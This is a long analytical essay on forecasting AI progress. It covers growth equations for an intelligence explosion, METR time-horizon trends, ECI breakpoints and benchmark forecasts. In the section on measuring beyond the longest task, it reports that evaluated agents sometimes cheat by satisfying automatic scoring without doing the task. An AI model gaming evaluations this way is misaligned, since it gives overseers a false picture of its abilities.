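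Starting from e (about 2.72), the rule f(A) = A log A takes A to 15 at time 1, 1,618 at time 2, about 530 million at time 3 and 5 × 10^23 at time 4. From the same start, f(A) = A^1.2 takes A to only about 430 million at time 4, and then to infinity at about 4.09. A log A is far ahead until almost the last moment, so the fact that it never reaches infinity should give little reassurance to anyone worried about how much AI will change in the next few years.

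The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred A log A in 2003 because it avoids an infinite value. Ord explains that it could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. Multiplying the number of researchers by the contribution of each gives A log A. Only a narrow range of rules gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Squaring the logarithm, to give A × (log A)², is enough to produce a singularity, while researchers who duplicate each other's work or run short of easy ideas could bring growth back to exponential or below. The range is much wider in models where each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

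### Why a finite record cannot settle the matter

The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, but any record of progress stops at the level of the best existing system. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the form of f.

Suppose A follows the r = 1.2 column to 3,125 at time 4, and its percentage growth rate then stays constant. A grows exponentially from then on and reaches about 464,000 at time 5, when the r = 1.2 column becomes infinite. Now suppose A follows the r = 0.9 column to 58 at time 5, and returns then improve to r = 1.2 with no sudden change in the speed of growth. A becomes infinite at time 12.5, even though its percentage growth rate had been falling until time 5.

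A forecast of a singularity can be wrong even without a sudden change in how A grows. Ord imagines a measure whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, and so on. If this pattern continued for ever, A would equal e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date even though percentage growth keeps rising. The equation in terms of A alone is dA/dt = f(A) = A × √(0.2 log A). A forecaster can estimate r at any moment as the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. When A has grown tenfold, just before the end of the seventh month, r is about 1.22. A forecaster who assumed that r would stay at that value would predict a singularity in the fourteenth month, when A will in fact be about 10,000 times its original level. By the time A has grown a thousandfold, the estimate of r has fallen to 1.07.

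Ord still counts an estimate above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends looking at how the estimate changes. That requires accurate data, and the available measures are rough. In a simulation with r = 2, Kendiukhov added random fluctuations to a model that would otherwise have reached infinity after 25 periods. Some runs exploded after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and others had not exploded after 200. Large fluctuations also made the singular growth look exponential.

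Kendiukhov therefore concedes that studying growth dynamics without also studying AI itself cannot show whether an explosion will transform the world. A forecaster who uses a particular value of r beyond the period covered by the data needs some reason to expect that value to last.

### Where the exponent could come from

Economists have a theory from which an exponent can be derived. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology:

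dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by 52%. The positive exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as A rises.

If the number of researchers is constant, r is 1 − β and growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology still grew exponentially because the population and the supply of researchers did. His equation is not closed, because it does not determine L.

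AI that does research supplies a link from A back to L. Let C be the compute devoted to research, and let A now be the efficiency of the AI, so that better software gets more research labour out of the same chips. The total labour is then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is constant, δ × C^λ is just the k of the power law, and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular whenever λ is larger than β, which means that the growing research force more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the work. The following values are invented, but they show how easily r can move across 1:

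| Who does the research | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of humans | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| AI on fixed compute | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| AI on fixed compute, with more duplication | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| AI on fixed compute, with ideas running out faster | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The same, with compute rising as the square root of A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

In the last case, better AI brings in money for more chips. Because C depends on A, the equation remains closed, but r now reflects the behaviour of investors and chipmakers as well as researchers.

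If compute grows on its own schedule, the equation is no longer closed. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.7, r is 0.9. If compute doubles in every unit of time, A grows from 1 to about 19,000 by time 5, compared with 58 if compute is constant. A forecaster who knows only the present value of A cannot tell which of these outcomes to expect.

Effective compute, C × A, is no better as the measure. The invented developers Ashby and Barlow have the same effective compute, but Barlow's methods are four times as efficient. If their AI systems did all their research, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, both would have the same research labour. Yet Barlow's efficiency would grow only 57% as fast as Ashby's in percentage terms, because Barlow has already used up more of the easy ideas.

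People also disagree about how much research labour extra copies of an AI would supply. In the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, a reader objected that identical copies bring no new ideas or training, and asked whether five instances of a chatbot would produce ideas five times as good. The co-author replied with the example of a laboratory that could duplicate a talented researcher named Ava. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring would have to take less and less talented people. The reader accepted that a couple of copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots. In Jones's equation, the reader's objection amounts to a lower λ, and lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 was enough to bring r from 1.2 to 0.9.

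Past data give some information about the exponents. If efficiency grows at a steady rate g while the human research force grows at a steady rate n, Jones's equation implies that λ/β = g/n. Efficiency that grows faster than the research force therefore points to an r above 1 once AI takes over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calibrates its model with the recent rate of software progress and the growth in research effort behind it. This gives a forecaster a reason to place r above or below 1, but it requires a record of the inputs, and the ratio may change at levels that nobody has reached.

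Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only the growth of efficiency. If A rises a hundredfold in Jones's equation, the same chips do the work of a hundred times as many researchers, but those researchers need not be any cleverer. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

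### Proportional gains and harder ideas

Philosophers have argued about the same feedback without equations. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument as a series of premises. Its crucial assumption, which he calls a proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers also considers a way the thesis might fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then levels off at about 21% above its starting point. Diminishing gains do not always impose a ceiling, though. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes more than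 10^19 generations.

Chalmers suggests restricting the thesis to a limited number of generations, perhaps 100, and to systems of a certain type, such as those with particular architectures. He also needs only some ability, not necessarily intelligence, that improves its possessor's capacity to create systems with more of the same ability and that brings other important abilities with it. Programming might be an example. These changes make the argument easier to defend but less independent of the substrate, because someone has to find out which architectures have the required property.

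In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that Chalmers gives very little evidence for the thesis. Chalmers says that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, and notes that people more intelligent than Turing may have been much worse at designing machines. This is a strong objection to the example, and a thesis about 100 generations needs evidence from more than one of them.

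Thorstad expects ideas to become harder to find, as fish do in a pond that people have already fished. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chip makers kept Moore's law going only by greatly increasing the labour and capital they put into research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

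Under Jones's equation, however, the semiconductor figures suggest an r above 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over the period, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The ratio of λ to β is therefore about 5, so if research labour had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would easily have outpaced the growing difficulty. Falling research productivity slows an explosion but prevents singular growth only if β is at least as large as λ.

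The calculation generously treats more transistors as more researchers. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and that many readers would not accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, since better chips require mines, factories and energy as well as ideas. Closed equations omit these physical requirements, which support his case better than the fishing pond does. Ord's limit also applies to his evidence, because falling productivity over forty years can't rule out better returns at some higher level.

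### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the rate of growth into two factors:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. An intelligent system can contribute to its own improvement, so optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence. Bostrom expected an intelligence explosion if recalcitrance stayed low for long enough.

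Neither optimisation power nor recalcitrance has a unit, but if the first is proportional to intelligence I and the second to I^s, dividing them gives a growth rate proportional to I^r, where r = 1 − s. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and singular only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The equation dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I), with I starting at 1, matches these figures closely. It assumes that outside researchers and the system contribute equally at first, and that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. Whether an explosion takes months or never happens depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance.

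Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, changed it. He made both optimisation power and recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence. For example:

dI/dt = (2I + 1) / (I + 1)

The rate of growth is 1.5 when I is 1, 1.91 when I is 10 and 1.99 when I is 100. It never exceeds 2, so growth becomes nearly linear and there is no explosion. Benthall argues that recalcitrance rises because finding improvements takes more effort once a system has made the easy ones.

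This seems similar to the fishing pond assumption, but it is stronger. In Jones's equation, β describes how much harder it becomes to raise A by 1%, whereas recalcitrance concerns gains of one unit. If β is 0.4 and A rises from 10 to 100, each further 1% takes about 2.5 times as much effective research as before. But 1% is now ten times as many units, so each unit takes only about a quarter as much. Research can therefore become harder in percentage terms while recalcitrance falls. Benthall's result requires easy improvements to run out fast enough that each additional unit takes more effort than the last, and the general claim that easy improvements are made first does not establish that.

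Benthall supports his view with an analysis of prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. A system that predicts by updating probabilities can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. Its calculations can at best be exact, and they can't run faster than its hardware allows. It can't intelligently improve its starting assumptions except by learning from data. Benthall leaves the recalcitrance of data open because it depends on the world the system is trying to predict.

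These ceilings show that improvement through algorithms alone must eventually stop, but not how far above present systems. The analysis is stronger evidence against the idea that recalcitrance depends only on intelligence, because recalcitrance also depends on access to faster chips and better data.

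## Extrapolating AI capability trends from their own past

A growth equation needs a figure for the speed of progress at levels that no system has reached. Forecasters who lack one usually use a trend model, which assumes that the best systems will keep improving at their past pace. But forecasters who start from the same scores can reach very different numbers because they make different modelling choices.

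### From scores to a doubling time

Forecasters usually chart only frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model when they came out. Companies also release many models that are small, cheap or behind their competitors, and a chart that included them would partly reflect what companies choose to sell. In January, METR (2026) published revised time horizons for 14 models, 11 of which were frontier models by this definition.

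The next step is to take the logarithm of the horizon, so that equal distances on the chart stand for equal numbers of doublings. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons for some well-known models, and four of them are enough to show the method:

| Model | Release | Months since GPT-4 | 50% horizon | Doublings from one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
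| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 21 | 40 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | 3 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 | 12 hours | 9.5 |

The forecaster then fits a straight line to the last column:

log2(horizon in minutes) = c + m/T

Here m is the number of months since GPT-4, c is the height of the line at GPT-4, and T is the doubling time. The least-squares line has a doubling time of 4.8 months, or 3.4 months if GPT-4 is left out and the line is fitted to the other three models.

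Fitting a straight line to logarithms assumes exponential growth. METR tested this assumption in its first paper on time horizons, using models released between early 2019 and March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted those data much better than a hyperbola (a form of singular growth) or a straight line fitted to the horizons in minutes. METR decided against an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth had not yet slowed and small differences in the data would therefore have produced very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show whether one exists.

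### Three doubling times for one series

METR's January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year:

| Models released | Old tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
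| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For models older than GPT-4, both columns in the first row use the old estimates, because METR did not test those models again.)

The table also gives reason to be cautious about the steeper trends, because the slope depends partly on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter on the revised tasks than on the old ones, even though most of the models are the same. On the revised tasks, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the revised tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

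A doubling time of about four months has since become the common summary. METR's first estimate was about seven months, and four months is close to the later figure for models since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, wrongly attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart.

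Minutes of human work may also be an uneven scale for measuring AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of this range in 2023, and o1 was past it by the end of 2024, so some of the rapid growth in 2024 required less improvement than it seems to have. But the slow progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from about 3.5 minutes to 5, falls in the same range. A corrected scale would make that period look even slower, so it's unclear whether the correction would weaken the case for an acceleration.

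### A projection and its error

Suppose a forecaster in late November 2025 starts from the newly released Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, and applies each doubling time in turn:

| Doubling time | Expected in early February 2026 | Expected at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7 hours | 22 hours |
| 131 days | 8 hours | 44 hours |
| 89 days | 10 hours | 118 hours |

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. That is above all three expectations, but the 95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes them all. A forecaster can't determine which doubling time is right from a single new model at this level, even though the choice changes the December forecast more than fivefold.

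Cotra (2026) describes such a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she extended the long-run trend and got a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out with a measured time horizon of 12 hours, only one doubling short of her median, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. It has human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

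METR (2026) reviewed its statistical assumptions in March, after correcting a mistake in them. The program that fitted each model's success curve had penalised steep curves. The resulting flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so the mistake exaggerated both growth and the latest values. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

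Other reasonable choices would have lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 further. Excluding the public tasks lowers it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. A rough correction for errors in the human times gives 7 hours 38 minutes.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its performance improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted success curve decline gradually, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter one.

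Errors in the level matter less for forecasts of when something will happen. At 131 days per doubling, a 20% error shifts the forecast by about six weeks, and a twofold error shifts it by a little over four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis in November, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who had failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted failed human attempts.

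ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and horizons would actually be doubling faster than the chart shows.

### Looking for a bend in the ECI

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same result with the original version of the index. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and the best fit put the breakpoint in April 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95.

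Two joined lines nearly always fit better than one, so Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. When every model began to improve twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When nothing had changed, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a quarter of all periods contained a real doubling of pace and the method caught every one, it would flag 25 of every 100 periods correctly and about 28 wrongly, so just over half of its alarms would be false. The measured ratio of 1.95 was also just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for an acceleration.

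The time horizon offers some support. Ho and colleagues estimated a conversion between the two measures, under which 0.352 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of 6.4 months, and 0.689 to 3.3 months. METR's figures are 6.4 months (196 days) for the full series and 2.9 months (89 days) since 2024. The two measures use different tasks, so a fault in one set of tests is a less likely explanation. But they cover many of the same models, and the conversion comes from METR's data, so they are not two independent findings.

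Ho and colleagues nevertheless used a single line for their forecast. It rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and gives a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. The growth rate they found after April 2024 is above that interval. If it continued for three years, the forecast horizon would be nearly five times as long. The interval covers the scatter of the points around one line, but not the larger uncertainty about whether the trend follows a single line.

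Ho and colleagues' test of an earlier starting point shows the problem on a smaller scale. Extending the trend line from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that raised the frontier after that date was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues note that they deliberately chose the worst starting date for the forecast.

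In November 2026 a possible second bend appeared in data from the developer Anthropic. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal records. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main statistical result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement, a roughly twofold speed-up with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

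The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The two readings lead to very different forecasts, because after a jump growth resumes at the old rate from a higher level, while a steeper slope moves capabilities further above the old trend every month.

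The size of the bend is uncertain. Infobae reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow base period would inflate the ratio. Outsiders also cannot repeat most of the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Multiplying this ratio by the one for April 2024 would not show that progress is nearly four times as fast as in 2023, because the earlier break comes from the best models of all developers and the later one from a single company's models.

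### Did new training methods bend the curve?

Developers changed how they build models several times over the period these series cover. Up to GPT-4, they relied mainly on larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of text. With o1, in late 2024, OpenAI added reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. o1 also used more computation at answer time, by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. Meanwhile, developers were turning models into agents, which use tools such as a command line and work through a task in many steps.

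Across METR's full series, the time horizon seems to have grown at a steady exponential rate through all of these changes, since a doubling time of about seven months fits the whole period from 2019 to 2025 well. Among models released since 2024, growth seems to have sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The same data support both descriptions, because a few years of faster growth at the end barely worsen the fit of a trend line through the whole period.

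The ECI's break falls in April 2024, several months before reasoning models arrived with o1. In Ho and colleagues' table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, rises from 1.81 in its June 2024 version to 1.97 in its October version, already a faster pace than the 0.352 units a year before the break. The first reasoning models then raised the frontier to 2.28, and GPT-5 raised it to 2.65. But with so few frontier models, the calculated date could easily be some months off, so it can't establish or rule out reasoning as the main cause of the break.

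Even if the timing matched exactly, several explanations would remain. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning arrived in the same models, while developers were improving their tools and benchmark writers were producing tests that separated models more sharply. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR approached the same problem at Anthropic. METR looked at records of the possible causes and ruled out faster growth in computing power. New data, a wave of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR needed inside information about the company to do this, because the curve alone would have been compatible with any of these causes.

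Experiments on a single model are better evidence than dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECI is 4.4 points higher when it can reason at length than in its ordinary setting. The growth rate that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024 is about 16 points a year on Epoch's present scale, so the gain from extra reasoning equals about three months of progress at that rate. Because the model is the same in both settings, the comparison isolates the effect of computation at answer time, but it doesn't measure how much the reinforcement learning had already added to both.

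A curve that stays straight through a change of method can also be explained in more than one way. Barlow, the invented developer that ran out of money for chips, kept gaining 20 points a year because a new training method happened to make up for the missing compute. Its scores would look the same if the training method made no difference. To tell whether reasoning models kept the trend going or added to it, a forecaster would have to know that pretraining was running into difficulties in 2024, and how severe they were.

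### Forecasting from the date or from compute

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple trend model, which predicts benchmark scores from an AI model's release date, with a simple input model, which predicts them from the logarithm of its training compute. Each was tested in a one-step and a two-step version. The one-step version fitted an S-shaped curve from the date or compute directly to the benchmark score. The two-step version fitted a straight line from the date or compute to an intermediate measure of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to the score.

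They used two intermediate measures. One is PC-1, a combination of a model's scores on several benchmarks, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Combining two starting points with three routes gave six methods.

The test data were 38 models with scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. This kept later results out of the fitting. The errors below are for frontier models, where 0.10 is a typical miss of 10 percentage points:

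| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting from the date through PC-1 gave the smallest error, and the date did better than compute with both intermediate measures. This favours the trend model, but the comparison put compute at a disadvantage because the compute figures covered only pretraining and did not account for better algorithms. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date is a good combined proxy for compute and algorithmic progress, especially at the frontier. A fuller input model might have predicted better than the trend model.

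Release date is a less reliable predictor outside the frontier. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all 38 models, date was the worst of the four predictors, with an error of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for compute and 0.068 for PC-1. A small model and a large one released in 2024 have similar dates but very different scores. Date works as a predictor when competition makes the leading developers' compute and new ideas increase predictably with time.

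The test used short windows, some of only two months, and the frontier contained few models, so it gives little evidence about forecasts two or three years ahead. Most of the models also came from the period of larger pretraining, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might make progress faster than they predicted.

They then used the date and Elo to forecast agents' scores in January 2026. They chose Elo over PC-1 because nearly all frontier models had ratings, and they no longer had compute figures for most of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54% for agents with simple supporting software and 87% for those with the best available. The distinction mattered because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their own simple software and 62% with the best public version.

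The outcome was reasonably close to the higher forecast. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six percentage points below the prediction for January. The best agents were predicted to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

But SWE-bench Verified turned out to be a poor test at that level. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A programmer whose correct solutions failed on all the faulty problems would score at most 84%, so the forecasts of 87% and 90% were partly predictions of how well models would cope with bad tests or remember the answers. The near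 miss is therefore weak evidence that the method predicts programming ability.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted 55% to 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches a human expert. They expected RE-Bench to reach 1 around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, suggest that progress was faster than the central forecast. On four public RE-Bench tasks where Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. However, these are rates of passing a threshold, which can rise much faster than the average scores in the forecast.

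### Beyond the longest task

A trend in the time horizon can continue beyond what METR's tasks can measure. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In spring 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long. METR now marks all values above 16 hours as unreliable. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, so the suite she had in mind cannot show whether she was right.

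METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was even less informative. It produced horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Agents sometimes cheat by satisfying the automatic scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such attempts with software, and several people then review the suspicious ones and change their scores where necessary.

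An agent's measured success rate depends on how cheating is scored. In an invented set of ten attempts at a long task, the agent succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three, and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the examiner discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. There is a case for each rule. An employer who wants the work done would count cheating as failure. But the agent might have succeeded honestly in some of those four attempts if it hadn't found a shortcut, so counting them as failures may understate its ability.

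The limited length of the tasks then magnifies the difference. If the slope of the success curve is 1, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours imply success rates of 27%, 70% and 90% on a 30-hour task. Few tasks are near that length, so changing the score of one or two can move the fitted curve from one horizon to another. Any horizon above 30 hours is extrapolated beyond the data. The highest of METR's three values is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress, so the measurement cannot show whether the trend had stopped, continued or sped up. METR did not regard the June figures as robust.

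METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A longer suite can extend the series for checkable work, but it also makes it harder to treat that series as a measure of growth in general ability.

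Records of real work give further reason to doubt such extrapolations. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons on actual research tasks at OpenAI are far shorter than METR's. He also argues that, at 80% reliability, they grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of agents working alone on the company's research rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

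METR's formula converts these rates into rough horizons if we take the middle of each group's range as its typical task length. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The later figure is far below the 12 hours METR measured for a model released in February, but the pace is similar to METR's. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. These estimates are uncertain because the curve is based on only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Still, the calculation suggests how Naam and the people he criticises could both be right about the same agents. The faster trend can be used to forecast work that someone will check, but forecasting when agents can work unsupervised requires the slower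 one.

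## Why some technology trends outlast the technology beneath them

A forecaster who extends a capability trend several years ahead assumes that it will survive changes in the methods behind it. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from the history of computing. Over the past century or so, engineers have built calculating machines from electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that the computing power a dollar buys kept growing at least exponentially through all of these changes. Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, covers only the most recent part of this history.

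If Kurzweil is right, someone in 1950 could have forecast the price of computing in 1990 without knowing about integrated circuits, which nobody had yet invented. The forecast would not have depended on the hardware, even though the hardware changed several times in between.

### A chain of S-curves

Kurzweil explains the long trend as a chain of S-curves. A new technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as engineers approach its limits. By then a successor has appeared, and it continues the improvement. The smooth curve along the top of the chain is called its envelope.

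In an invented example, each technology improves tenfold before it levels off, and the next one starts from the level its predecessor reached:

| Year | Successor every 5 years | Successor every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 30 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If a new technology arrives every five years, performance doubles about every 18 months, but if one arrives every ten years, doubling takes three years, even though each technology is as good as before. The envelope is exponential in both cases because the technologies arrive at regular intervals.

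A forecaster who extends the envelope doesn't need to know what the next technology will be, but has to assume that it will arrive on time. Small irregularities matter little. If each technology is ten times better than the last, successors that arrive after 3, 7, 4 and 6 years still bring a 10,000-fold improvement in 20 years. A steady change in the intervals matters more. If they lengthen to 5, 6, 7 and 8 years, the same improvement takes 26 years and the percentage growth rate keeps falling. If each interval is instead a fifth shorter than the last (5 years, 4, 3.2 and so on), infinitely many fit into 25 years, and growth reaches a mathematical singularity.

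Kurzweil believes that the pace has been rising. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite studies that found computers improved super-exponentially over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less.

Performance figures give little warning that an envelope is about to end. In year 19 of the first column, the fourth technology is levelling off, as the previous three did. The figures look the same whether a fifth technology will appear in a year or never.

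### Trends that people aim for

Successor technologies might arrive regularly because their developers are trying to keep to a schedule. Yudkowsky (2013) raises this possibility for Moore's law in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the industry's expectations, while the difficulty of making better chips rose unevenly. In the 1990s, American chip makers began publishing joint roadmaps setting out what each coming generation of chips would require and when. A maker of chip-manufacturing equipment then has good reason to be ready on the roadmap's date, and little to gain from being ready two years early.

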